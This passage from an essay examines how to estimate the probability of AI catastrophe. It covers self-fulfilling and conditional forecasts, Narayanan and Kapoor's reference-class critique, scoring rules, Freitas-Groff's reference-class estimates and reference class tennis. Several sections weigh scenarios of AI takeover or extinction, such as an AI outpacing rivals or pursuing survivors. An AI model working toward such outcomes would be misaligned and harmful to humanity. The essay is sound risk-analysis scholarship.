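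Self-fulfilling forecasts cause a different problem. Suppose two rival countries are developing AI, and each will hold back only if it expects the other to do so. If the published risk is below 30%, each expects the other to hold back, so both do and the true risk is 10%. If the published risk is 30% or more, each expects the other to race, so both race and the true risk is 70%. Forecasts of 10% and 70% would therefore both be right, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them, even though publishing the second leads to seven times as much risk. The critic had a similar worry about company and national leaders saying that they don't expect their rivals to slow down.

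It is hard to know which of these examples is closest to AI. A high p(doom) could lead one government to regulate and another to race before its rivals do, and some readers will despair. The problem hardly arises for most people, because one person's estimate has little influence. It matters much more for the head of a large AI company or for a widely reported survey of experts. The critic accepted that it can be useful to ask yourself privately whether cooperation is likely, and objected mainly to publicly treating failure as settled.

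### Conditional forecasts and what they leave unsolved

Forecasters can avoid much of this trouble by giving a separate probability for each course of action. The equation with 0.6 and 0.5 describes a world in which the risk is 60% without strong action and 10% with it, and in which the chance of strong action happens to equal the published number:

(1 − *f*) × 0.6 + *f* × 0.1 = 0.6 − 0.5 × *f*.

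A forecaster in that world can publish both the 60% and the 10%. Doing so may change how likely her readers are to act, but it won't make either figure false. In the two-country example, she can publish a 10% risk if both hold back and a 70% risk if they race, and both governments can then see what they would gain from an agreement. The husband might tell his wife that he is worried about the marriage if they keep living in different cities, but hardly worried if they don't. Conditional forecasts also answer most of Nielsen's objection, because readers can see that people have a choice and how much depends on it.

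The forecaster still has to describe the conditions well. A writer in the thread about Yudkowsky's question suggested separating the overall risk from the risk if people build superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques. Another replied that nobody will build it with present techniques, so the second figure might drastically overestimate the danger. He or she added that people would quote that figure as a forecast of what will happen. "Strong action" is also a vague condition, since it could mean a treaty with inspections or a few speeches.

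Readers can also mistake a conditional forecast for a measure of what an action would achieve. Imagine that AI turns out to be either hard or easy to control, and that governments take strong action only if it is hard. Such action would halve the risk in either case, from 80% to 40% if control is hard and from 10% to 5% if it is easy. Someone who looks only at whether governments acted will find a 40% risk when they did and a 10% risk when they didn't, and might conclude that action makes disaster four times as likely. A government deciding what to do needs to compare the risk with and without action in the same circumstances.

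Conditional forecasts are also difficult to check. If governments take strong action, nobody finds out whether the risk without it was 50%. Epidemic modellers faced this difficulty with Ebola and COVID-19, when people changed their behaviour and the worst projected outcomes did not occur.

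## The view that AI catastrophe has no usable reference class

Conditional forecasts also contain probabilities, which a forecaster may have to defend to someone who doubts them. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that nobody can do this for human extinction by AI. If the two of them announced an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years, they write, readers would ask for evidence before taking the figure seriously. They think a p(doom) deserves the same treatment. A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with similar past cases, a theory that implies the probability, or her own record of good judgement, but they conclude that none of these works for AI.

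### Past cases and theories

Past cases are a good guide only if the process behind them resembles the process behind the next one. Narayanan and Kapoor place events on a spectrum by how close that resemblance is. Coin tosses are at one end, because the next toss works just like the last thousand. Car accidents come next, then geopolitical events such as a Greek exit from the euro, and extinction by AI is further along still. People have proposed animal extinctions and past upheavals such as the industrial revolution as reference classes for it, but Narayanan and Kapoor reject these for the same reason they reject accidents with mass deaths.

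They also concede that AI differs from other events in degree and not in kind, since no event has one correct reference class. That leaves the question of how large an error is too large. Insurers may be able to tolerate an error of 20%, but for AI policy the answer depends on the decision. A minister who wants to hire ten more specialists can probably accept an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten, but one who wants to shut down an industry probably can't.

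A theory can make up for missing cases if it describes the process well enough. The authors' example is Sherlock Holmes, who puts the chance of catching his suspect on a stakeout at exactly two-thirds. He can be so precise because he has worked out that the man is looking for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon, and only the jewel's location is uncertain.

Asteroid impact is their exception among threats to humanity, because it combines past cases with a theory. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as energy rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that impacts with ten times the energy are ten times as rare. If impacts of a certain size happen once a year, scientists can infer that impacts with a million times the energy happen about once in a million years, even though nobody has seen one. They can then use data from nuclear weapons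 tests and some physics to work out what size of impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin world agriculture. Nobody has a similar rule for getting from small AI accidents to an AI takeover, because an accident such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice isn't a smaller version of a takeover.

Asteroid risk is also simpler to estimate because asteroids head toward Earth whatever people do. A reader of the newsletter AI as Normal Technology pointed out that scientists can estimate the danger first and think about deflecting the asteroid afterwards. An AI forecast can't leave out human activity in this way, because there is no danger to estimate unless people build the AI.

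Some people have tried to supply a theory anyway. One reader multiplied five probabilities: that very capable AI arrives (95%), that people build powerful agents before controlling them becomes easy (65%), that attempts to give those agents acceptable goals fail (20%), that the agents are able to take over (50%), and that no well-behaved AI stops them (15%). The product is about 1%. Another reader objected that there are many AI companies and many routes to disaster, so a single chain of events leaves out much of the risk. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, 2026) instead classifies the ways humanity might survive and uses the classification to make rough estimates of P(doom). Such calculations help two people find the step on which they disagree. But changing the 20% to 60% triples the answer, and there is no equivalent of the nuclear test data to show which figure is right.

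### Can a track record reveal exaggeration?

A forecaster without past cases or a theory can still ask people to trust her track record. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an excellent election forecaster wouldn't persuade us of an alien landing, because the two subjects are too different. They add that even if skill carries over between subjects, we can't tell from a track record whether someone exaggerates very small risks.

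They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F knows and reports each one. G knows them too but never gives a figure below 1%, so G says 1% even when the true chance is one in a million. F is clearly the better forecaster. How many forecasts would each have to make before F had a 95% chance of scoring better than G?

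The number of forecasts needed to tell F from G depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower Brier scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. According to the paper, telling F from G would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

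It takes so many because F's advantage is tiny compared with the effect of luck. F and G behave differently only on the 1% of questions where the true chance is below 1%. On a question where it is 0.1%, the event almost certainly won't happen, and F will then score 0.000001 and G 0.0001, a gain of about 0.0001 for F. On a single question with a forecast of 70%, luck can change the score by 0.4, which is about as much as F gains on 4,000 of the 0.1% questions.

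If ε is the lowest probability that G will give, F's average advantage over all the questions is roughly ε² with the logarithmic score and ε³ with the Brier score. The effect of luck on an average of N scores shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, so N has to be around 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁶, respectively, to distinguish F's advantage from luck. For an ε of 0.01, that means a hundred million scores or a trillion. If G's lowest forecast were 10%, ten thousand or a million would be enough.

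The paper's conclusion that nobody could detect this sort of exaggeration in practice is too strong, because it depends on F and G answering different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would be identical wherever the true chance was above 1%, and most of the luck would cancel out. By a similar calculation for the logarithmic score, detecting the exaggeration would take about a hundred thousand questions, or about a thousand if all of them concerned events with a true chance below 1%. A large tournament on rare events could include a thousand such questions. It would show that G exaggerates the risk of, say, bank failures and earthquakes, but we would still have to decide whether G does the same with AI. So the difficulty is still the lack of similar cases, and the scoring argument adds less than its huge numbers suggest.

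The paper also suggests that the logarithmic score itself inflates estimates. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, so on this argument anyone who is unsure should report the high end of her range. The more exact rule, given in a footnote, is to report the average of the probabilities she considers possible. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 3%, she should report about 1%, which is ten times the middle value. But 1% is also the figure she should use when deciding whether to pay for protection, so it seems wrong to call it inflated.

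Their suspicion about who makes the forecasts is more convincing. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The authors don't examine biases in the other direction in any detail. They think those who want to restrict other people's freedom have to justify their estimates first.

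### What governments owe the people they restrict

This burden of proof is central to the argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to p(doom) in general. They don't mind academics forecasting extinction or companies using the forecasts privately. But a government that acts on a forecast has to explain it to the public, unlike someone who gives odds on a horse race. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Companies that benefit from these models would lose them because of a number that nobody can explain. Officials may not understand the number either. For example, Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

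*AI as Normal Technology*, which the same two writers published with the Knight Institute in April 2025, repeats the argument and adds that the rest of the cost-benefit calculation is just as uncertain. Nobody can reliably say how much society would lose by restricting AI, and the paper argues that some restrictions might make a catastrophe more likely. It recommends that governments choose policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be false, such as whistleblower protection and early warning systems.

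The Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government measures. The essay accepts that precaution is sometimes right, but asks for a stronger justification when a measure restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. It prefers spending on defenses for hospitals and power grids, and on screening orders for synthetic biology. It argues mainly that restrictions would have serious drawbacks and gain only a few months, because open models are not far behind the best closed ones. This argument hardly relies on probability estimates being unreliable.

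### Acting without a number

Several readers of AI as Normal Technology replied that governments can't avoid judging how likely catastrophe is by refusing to state a probability. One wrote that any choice about which dangers to prioritise reflects a judgement of how likely they are. Suppose a safety rule would cost £2 billion, and would prevent £1 trillion of damage if a disaster were otherwise going to happen. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of disaster without it is above 0.2%. A minister who rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower, even if she never states a number.

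She could have another reason for rejecting it. A court can acquit someone for lack of evidence without claiming that he is probably innocent, and a minister might likewise refuse to restrict people without proof. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's position, but they don't always keep to it. Their 2024 essay says that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, and one reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. In 2025 they also recommended cautious support for open models, while admitting that this might make a superintelligence harder to control. They seem to be assuming that an uncontrollable superintelligence is fairly unlikely.

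Another reader gave an example they thought came from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Suppose we learned from a very reliable source that aliens would reach Earth in twenty years, but knew nothing about what they were like. We would have no reference class for their arrival and not much theory, yet it would be absurd not to worry. The reader thought it would be worth spending 0.5% of American GDP to influence what the aliens wanted, if we could. The same reader guessed that the risk of extinction from AI was only about 1 in 10,000.

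Russell's example shows that a danger can deserve attention without a reference class. The aliens' arrival is certain in his example, whereas the hypothetical 80% probability in Narayanan and Kapoor's has no evidence behind it. People who expect superintelligence soon will find Russell's example closer to AI, while those who doubt that anyone will build it will prefer Narayanan and Kapoor's. Neither example helps to settle how likely superintelligence is.

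### What a number tells a listener

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends giving probabilities for events that can't be repeated. Alexander compares a fair coin, a coin that you suspect is biased without knowing which way, and an unknown process whose outcomes somebody has divided into "heads" and "tails". He argues that you should give heads a 50% chance in all three cases, though you know far more about the first. He concludes that a probability describes the balance between outcomes and not the amount of evidence, which a listener can ask about separately.

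Alexander also describes Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters. An oil trader who uses their estimates, such as a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, will do better over the long run than one who guesses, because the team is well calibrated. Alexander says that anyone who refuses to call such a figure a probability can call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way. His shmrobability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 is 20%.

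Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him that unique events can have probabilities. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* is more critical. It points out that a practised forecaster's 17% chance of a ceasefire is useful because the same person has said 17% about hundreds of other things, and roughly 17% of them happened. There is no such collection of forecasts for AI extinction. So although it makes sense for Alexander to state his 20%, he can't cite Samotsvety's reliability as a reason to trust it. The essay also objects that no outcome could show that a p(doom) of 30% was wrong. That is true of any single forecast strictly between 0 and 100%, but people can check a hundred forecasts about ceasefires. The essay cites Hájek's view that the reference class problem affects personal credences as well as frequencies, since a person has to decide what kind of event she is considering before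 she can say how likely it is.

### Ranges instead of points

Alexander thinks that someone who knew nothing about AI should put the chance that it can destroy the world at 50%. This has the problem Wiblin found with nuclear war, because the same ignorance would justify 50% for both the next fifty years and the next hundred. Someone who knows nothing can avoid the contradiction by answering "0 to 100%" for both periods and narrowing the range as she learns more.

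Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, describe how an assessor can leave some probability unassigned. The assessor might decide that humanity's record of adapting to change supports a 30% probability of surviving the next thousand years and a 10% probability of not surviving. The other 60% stays unassigned, so the chance of survival is anywhere between 30% and 90%. They also recommend following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses separate sets of terms for likelihood and confidence.

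A range can be enough for a decision. Suppose a minister thinks that the risk in the earlier example is between 0.1% and 10%. A rule that costs £500 million and would prevent the same £1 trillion of damage is worth having if the risk is above 0.05%. Her whole range is above that, so she should adopt the rule. A rule that costs £200 billion would need a risk above 20%, so she should reject it. The £2 billion rule needs a risk above 0.2%, which falls inside her range, so she can't decide on it from the range alone. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible, so they test a policy only at the bottom of the range. One reader suggested that governments should also check whether their policies would still be good if the risk were high.

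To assess how well researchers estimate catastrophic risks, Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and rated ten methods for rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness. Every source they found on AI relied at least partly on opinion, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But estimates based on data and a model weren't always much better. Two analyses of the risk that research on altered flu viruses would cause a pandemic used the same simple model, and their results differed by a factor of more than ten million, so AI may be less of an exception than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest.

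Beard and colleagues still think people need numbers to set priorities, and they recommend more careful ways of questioning experts. David Manheim, for example, asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural epidemic that kills a billion people. When some disputed that it could ever happen, he asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and then what such a disease would have to be like. In the end only one still called it impossible, by then because public health measures would always be sufficient. The interviews produced reasons that other people could examine, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor say governments need.

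Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute replied to the survey in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, explaining that the methods that gave the best results were also the hardest to use. Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted this in *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), but thought that researchers could easily make their work both more rigorous and more accessible. Baum also questioned whether people always need to quantify a risk. If an action reduces a risk and has no downside, it is worth taking however small the risk is. That is a good argument for whistleblower protection, but it doesn't help much with licensing powerful AI models. Licensing would have serious downsides, so a government needs at least a rough idea of the risk.

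### Precision and legitimacy

These replies don't answer the objection to precision. Nobody has a method for showing that a p(doom) of 15% is a better estimate than 5%, so a government shouldn't choose between two policies because of that difference. The same objection applies to anyone who calls the risk negligible. But it doesn't rule out rough ranges, and the minister needed only a rough range to decide on two of her three rules.

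Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about legitimacy is partly right. An unexplained number is a poor reason to restrict people, but a government can give its reasons without relying on a number, as governments do when they pay for pandemic preparedness. It is also unclear who should bear the burden of proof. A company that builds a dangerous system exposes other people to a risk that they might reasonably reject, and regulators expect the operator of a nuclear power station to show that it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to compare AI with encryption software, which the American government tried to restrict before online banking came to depend on it. To choose between these comparisons, a government has to judge, even if only roughly, how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

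## The view that several imperfect reference classes are better than none

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the proposed reference classes for AI one at a time and reject each as too different. Other forecasters would combine them. They accept that every class is a poor match, but they expect some of the errors to cancel out. They also think starting from a rough figure is safer than relying on how plausible a story sounds.

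### How forecasters combine classes

The method grew out of research on planning. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum, which its members expected to finish within two and a half years. A curriculum expert on the team then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years. He and Dan Lovallo told this story in a 1993 essay, where they argued that the outside view usually gives more realistic forecasts than the inside view. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, later turned the idea into a formal budgeting procedure, which the British government adopted. If one in five past railways cost more than 1.5 times its original estimate, a planner who will accept a 20% chance of overspending should budget for 1.5 times her own estimate.

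A planner can find plenty of finished railways, but no country had ever left the euro. In September 2015 the forecasting site Good Judgment Open asked its users, *Before 1 January 2017, will it be officially announced that Greece is leaving the eurozone?* A forecaster could have started from the three classes that Tetlock suggested. Suppose, with invented figures, that she finds a 20% rate of exit after failed negotiations, a 1% rate of withdrawal from comparable agreements, and a 12% rate of forced conversion among countries under similar financial pressure, all over about fifteen months. She thinks the negotiations are the closest match, so she gives them half the weight. She gives 20% to the withdrawals and 30% to the conversions:

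0.5 × 20% + 0.2 × 1% + 0.3 × 12% = 13.8%.

Then she adjusts for the specifics of this case. Greece had agreed a new loan with its creditors the month before, so she might go down to 8%. A colleague who swaps the first two weights would start from 8.1% instead of 13.8%, a fairly small difference given that the rates differ by a factor of twenty. Greece stayed, and the site closed the question as "no".

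Real base rates can be hard to find. Jones (2015), writing for the World Economic Forum, cites a count by the consultancy Oxford Economics of more than 70 currency-union break-ups since 1945. That is about one a year, but a forecaster also needs to know how many countries could have left. If there were 50 in a typical year, the rate is 2% a year, and if there were 200, it is 0.5%. Only three of the exits involved countries about as developed as Greece: Ireland in 1979, Slovakia in 1993 and Argentina in 2002. A strict forecaster might exclude Slovakia because it had just become a separate country, and Argentina because it had its own peso, which it had tied to the dollar.

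Even a rough method might have helped, because published estimates of the chance that Greece would leave the eurozone were far apart. According to Dawn's *Forecasts about Greek eurozone exit*, BNP Paribas put it at about 20%, Standard & Poor's at 50% and the economist Mohamed El-Erian at 85%, and none of them said by when. In *How much better can we get*, Tetlock asks how much it would have been worth in July 2015 to know that the chance was 20% and not 40%. For a company that would lose €10 million if Greece left, insurance costing €3 million is a bad purchase at 20% and a good one at 40%.

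There is some evidence that reference classes help. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reviews the results of Tetlock's team in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The team taught some of its volunteers several principles, and only the use of reference classes was associated with significantly better forecasts. Kokotajlo suspects this may be partly because questions with a good reference class are easier. He also found that the best forecasters often combined several classes.

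But nearly all the tournament questions concerned events less than a year away, and an AI catastrophe may be a very different kind of problem. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016), in *Superforecasting*, advise companies not to spend effort improving their judgement about problems that are too hard, such as predicting when the next game-changing technology will appear.

### A list of classes for AI

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff applied the method to superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is better than people at intellectual work in general. He estimated the chance that such an AI causes human extinction and the share of humanity's resources that it would come to control. AI control of resources could be harmless, since an AI might manage them as people wish.

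He gives the most weight to what happened when intelligent species appeared. People often say that humans might depend on a superhuman AI as gorillas now depend on humans, so he looked at what the biological record implies. About half of all megafauna species (very large animals such as mammoths) died out after humans arrived, as did 67% of megafauna genera, which are groups of related species. On current trends, about 16% of mammal species could be extinct within a century. He also uses invasive species, because they bring new abilities into an ecosystem. Each mammal predator that people introduced to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by roughly 0.6 percentage points.

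These rates depend heavily on which species Freitas-Groff counts as intelligent. If humans are the only one, the megafauna rate is 50%. But humans are also one of eight great ape species, and as far as he knows the other seven have driven nothing extinct, so the average for a great ape is 6.25%. Across the roughly 450 primate species, the average is 0.11%. He includes all three figures. Someone might object that an AI cleverer than people won't resemble a typical ape, let alone a typical primate. But a forecaster who looks only at humans has picked the one species known for causing extinctions.

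Freitas-Groff's second most important class contains other dangers that people say could end humanity, such as nuclear war and pandemics, if somebody has estimated their probability from data or physical models. One of his sources puts the yearly chance that nuclear war ends humanity, or causes a collapse with no recovery, at 1 in 2 million, and the equivalent chance for a pandemic at 1 in 100 million. A forecaster studying disasters that kill a tenth of humanity would need different data, such as the rates that Jacob Steinhardt compiled from past wars and epidemics. Freitas-Groff thinks these dangers probably give too low a figure for AI, because an AI with goals, unlike an asteroid, might pursue the survivors.

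A third class consists of earlier inventions that seemed threatening. None of them has caused human extinction, but a rate of zero would be overconfident, so he uses a standard statistical correction. It starts from a neutral assumption that counts as half an extinction in one invention, and then adds the record. After *n* inventions and no extinctions, the estimated rate is

0.5 / (*n* + 1).

Eighty-one harmless inventions give 0.61%, his lowest figure for this class, and seven give about 6%, close to his highest. So the estimate depends mostly on how many inventions he thinks seemed threatening, but also on the neutral assumption. Another common assumption, equivalent to having already seen one extinction in two inventions, would give 1.2% after 81 harmless ones.

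He gives less weight to the inventions and to his remaining classes than to species or known dangers. One of the remaining classes is the record of AI systems already in use, from which he extrapolates to an accident that kills eight billion people, though he calls the fit tenuous. Another is serious defects in products such as cars, drugs and meat. For the question about resources, he also looks at how much governments and companies control.

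His figures for extinction within fifty years are as follows.

| Reference class | Highest estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent or invasive species | 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Serious product defects | 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.0645% |
| AI systems already in use | 0.104% | 0.0718% | 0.139% |
| Other alleged extinction dangers | 0.056% | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |

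Two of Freitas-Groff's averages can't be right. The geometric mean for AI systems already in use is 0.139%, which is higher than the highest estimate that went into it, and the average for AI's share of the economy in fifty years is lower than his lowest estimate. The product figures count defects, including recalls in which nobody was at risk of death, so it is strange to average them with extinctions. Freitas-Groff warns that the exercise is rough and depends on many judgement calls.

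He concludes that reference classes support a chance of extinction from AI by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages of about 0.03% to 4%. For the share of human resources that AI would control, he gives 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%. He thinks these estimates are enough to justify concern without relying on speculative arguments, but notes that most of the classes don't support a chance of extinction above 50%. He intended the figures as a starting point, and his own probabilities were higher after he added other arguments.

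### What the averaging rule does

The range from 0.03% to 4% comes from averaging the same reference classes in two ways, so it is not a margin of error. For extinction within fifty years, the arithmetic mean is 3.75% and the geometric mean is 0.032%.

The difference is larger still for one of his measures of resources, the share that a newly intelligent species controls in its first fifty years. He rescales the years because an AI might do in one year what took humans many. His data include the half of all land that people use, the 4% of animal biomass that consists of people and their livestock, and the same figures divided by the number of apes or primates. The estimates range from 50% down to less than one ten-billionth. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 5.99% and their weighted geometric mean is 0.0141%, so a forecaster can change the result by a factor of about 425 by choosing one mean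 over the other.

One very low estimate can greatly reduce a geometric mean, but it barely changes an arithmetic mean, which depends mostly on the largest estimate. Suppose three reference classes give risks of 10%, 1% and 0.001%. Their arithmetic mean is about 3.7%, and their geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is about 0.2%. If the lowest estimate falls to 0.00001%, the arithmetic mean is still about 3.7%, but the geometric mean drops to about 0.05%. (Freitas-Groff applies the geometric mean to odds instead of probabilities, which makes little difference when the numbers are this small.)

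Whether the arithmetic or geometric mean is better depends on what the estimates represent. If a forecaster thinks one of the classes is the right comparison but doesn't know which, she should use the arithmetic mean. This is the law of total probability again, with the classes in place of the government's possible actions. If three people have estimated the same risk and each may be off by a factor of ten in either direction, the geometric mean makes more sense, because it treats ten times too high and ten times too low as equal errors. Freitas-Groff's classes seem closer to the first case. The share of land that humans use and the share of biomass they make up are different quantities, not two estimates of the same one, and a forecaster who wants the expected share of resources needs an arithmetic mean in any case. I would therefore trust 5.99% more than 0.0141% as a summary of these data,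 although a badly chosen class with a high rate could easily inflate it.

The choice can decide a policy. The £2 billion safety rule from the last section was worth its cost if the risk was above 0.2%. A minister who put the risk at 3.75% would adopt the rule, and one who put it at 0.032% would reject it.

### Reference class tennis

Critics of the method worry more about the choice of classes. If two people disagree about AI, each can pick a class that supports their own view, and neither has a reason to concede. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis". In a passage quoted by Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky says that the players have different intuitions about which similarities matter, so they have to think about causes to settle the disagreement.

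In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued at length about which reference class AI belongs in on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Hanson put AI in a class with the start of farming and the start of industry. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth therefore sped up by a factor of more than 250 with farming and 60 with industry. A third change of that size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. But no single farm or factory had outgrown the rest of the world, so Hanson thought it unlikely that a single AI project would.

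Yudkowsky replied that farming and industry had not changed the human brain, whereas an AI could improve its own intelligence. He thought the evolution of human intelligence was a better comparison, and that one AI might pull ahead too quickly for anyone to catch up.

Hanson's reference class may support his conclusion less firmly than it seems to. It contains two transitions, and nobody took over in either. The formula that Freitas-Groff used for inventions puts the chance of a takeover in the next one at 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 17%, so even someone who accepts the class could be quite worried.

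Yudkowsky later complained, in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, that people use the phrase "outside view" to end an argument. Somebody names a class, announces that it settles the question, and treats any point about how AI differs as the kind of bias that the outside view is meant to correct. Freitas-Groff answers that people should use reference classes to start a conversation. He finds the complaint about tennis informative but not very damaging, because some classes are more plausible than others and a list shows which ones a person needs to reach a high or low estimate. On his list, for example, people who rely more on what humans did to other animals should be more worried.

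In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) thinks the phrase "outside view" causes much of the trouble. He had noticed people, including himself, using it for many different practices, such as taking a rate from a reference class, extending a trend, drawing an analogy, combining several models, deferring to experts, or distrusting a claim because it sounds weird. He recommends that people name the practice they mean instead of saying "outside view".

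Evidence for one practice doesn't necessarily support the others. The tournament gives some support to comparison classes and to combining forecasts, but none to dismissing an AI takeover because it sounds like science fiction. A commenter on the post made a similar point about trends. Extending twenty years of steady data by another five, they said, is much safer than picking five historical events with the same outcome and declaring that AI will be the sixth. Kokotajlo agreed, and added that much of what people call reference class forecasting is really analogy.

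The post opens with someone arguing that people must use the outside view for AGI because nobody has ever seen it arrive. Kokotajlo thinks this is backwards, since the outside view would work much better if AGI had arrived many times. Both may have a point, because a lack of past cases makes a reference class less reliable but also makes theories about AI harder to test.

His remedy was meant to stop a phrase from halting conversations, but one reader objected that the purpose of avoiding a word is to work out what you meant by it, after which you can use it again. The reader added that people had begun quoting the post's title in ways that didn't help discussions.

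### Why the rates don't settle the choice

Philosophers encountered the same problem long before anyone applied it to AI. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn imagined that nine out of ten English people are harmed by living in Madeira, but that nine out of ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. If John Smith is English and has tuberculosis, the two rates support opposite conclusions about whether he should go.

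The two rates don't determine Smith's risk. Suppose there are 1,000 English people in Madeira, of whom 900 come to harm, and 1,000 people with tuberculosis, of whom 100 do. If 50 people belong to both groups, all 50 or none of them could come to harm, so the risk for people like Smith could be anything from 0 to 100%. Averaging the two rates gives 50%, but that is a guess, because no one has checked how people in both groups fare.

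In the twentieth century Hans Reichenbach, who thought of probabilities as frequencies, recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This works well when each class lies inside the one before. It doesn't help Smith, because neither of his classes contains the other. Reichenbach recognised this difficulty and recommended collecting more cases from the overlap. Doctors could do that for Smith, but we can't do it for AI, because so far there are no cases of a new technology that is also a being more capable than humans.

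Hájek argues in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that treating probabilities as degrees of belief doesn't avoid the reference class problem. He suggests that probabilities are always relative to a condition. Smith has one probability of harm given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, and neither is his "real" probability. This removes the puzzle about which number is true, but Smith still has to decide which one to act on.

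Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) point out in *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* that some people argue every event is unique in some way. AI disaster is harder to forecast than most events because the candidate reference classes have such different rates. In Freitas-Groff's table, the arithmetic mean for species is over a thousand times the mean for other extinction dangers, so the weights given to each class matter far more than they did for Greece.

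### Can forecasters choose classes more fairly?

One proposal is to name the classes before looking up their rates, which would make it harder to pick a class for its answer. A reader of Freitas-Groff's report suggested adding other human species, such as the Neanderthals, since they were in much the same position when modern humans arrived. He had already looked into this and thought that perhaps one of about 18 species in the genus *Homo*, or roughly 6%, had died out because of modern humans, but he found the evidence too unclear to include. Because the figure seemed to agree with his other species data, he gave the species class more weight. He was open about this, and it may have been reasonable, but a forecaster who adjusts weights after seeing the rates can end up confirming her first guess.

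Naming classes in advance only partly prevents biased choices, because people already know roughly what they will find. A pessimist could choose megafauna extinctions because the mammoths died out, while an optimist could choose inventions because none has wiped out humanity. It would probably work better if the two of them drew up the list and the weights together, since each would object to the other's convenient choices. They would also have to agree on an averaging rule and on how to count cases within each class. For example, the megafauna extinction rate for "newly intelligent species" varies 450-fold depending on whether they compare AI with humans or with the average primate.

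Forecasters can also report the full range of their estimates, since a reader who sees only 4% can't tell that another defensible method gives 0.03%. If the minister applied Freitas-Groff's range, from 0.01% to about 17%, to her three safety rules, she could still reject the £200 billion rule, which needs a risk above 20%. She could no longer be sure of the £500 million rule, which needs a risk above 0.05%, and the £2 billion rule would remain undecided.

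Such a range also isn't a confidence interval. If someone adds a silly class with a rate of 90%, the range gets wider although nobody has learned anything about AI. If the people who draw up the list all overlook the same danger, the true risk could lie outside the range.

Yudkowsky proposes choosing classes by shared cause, which seems the most promising of the three proposals. This means working out why the past events happened and whether the same process could operate with AI. Humans drove many animals extinct by hunting them, and invasive species also spread disease, but these causes may have little to do with AI. Freitas-Groff replies that these are all ways in which a species expands and uses its surroundings without regard for its neighbours, and that an AI might do the same. He also quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who questions whether intelligence is the relevant cause, since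 chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

Choosing by cause requires a theory of how AI would behave, so it brings the inside view back into a method that was supposed to check it. People with different theories will still choose different classes, but they will know what they need to investigate. For instance, Hanson and Yudkowsky could ask why no early farming village or cotton mill took over the world. If the reason was that neighbours could copy a new method before its inventors got too far ahead, they should look at how quickly AI developers can copy one another, and whether an AI that improves itself would leave other developers enough time to catch up.

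## What epidemic forecasts show about outcomes that people can change

Whether an epidemic grows depends on choices, such as whom people meet, how they bury their dead and when governments close schools. Epidemics are the best test of whether anyone can forecast outcomes that people can change, because modellers publish figures for specific dates and health officials then count the cases. The forecasts have varied in quality. The two most famous figures, 1.4 million cases of Ebola and 510,000 British deaths from COVID-19, were projections of what would happen if nobody reacted, but people did react.

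### Ebola in West Africa

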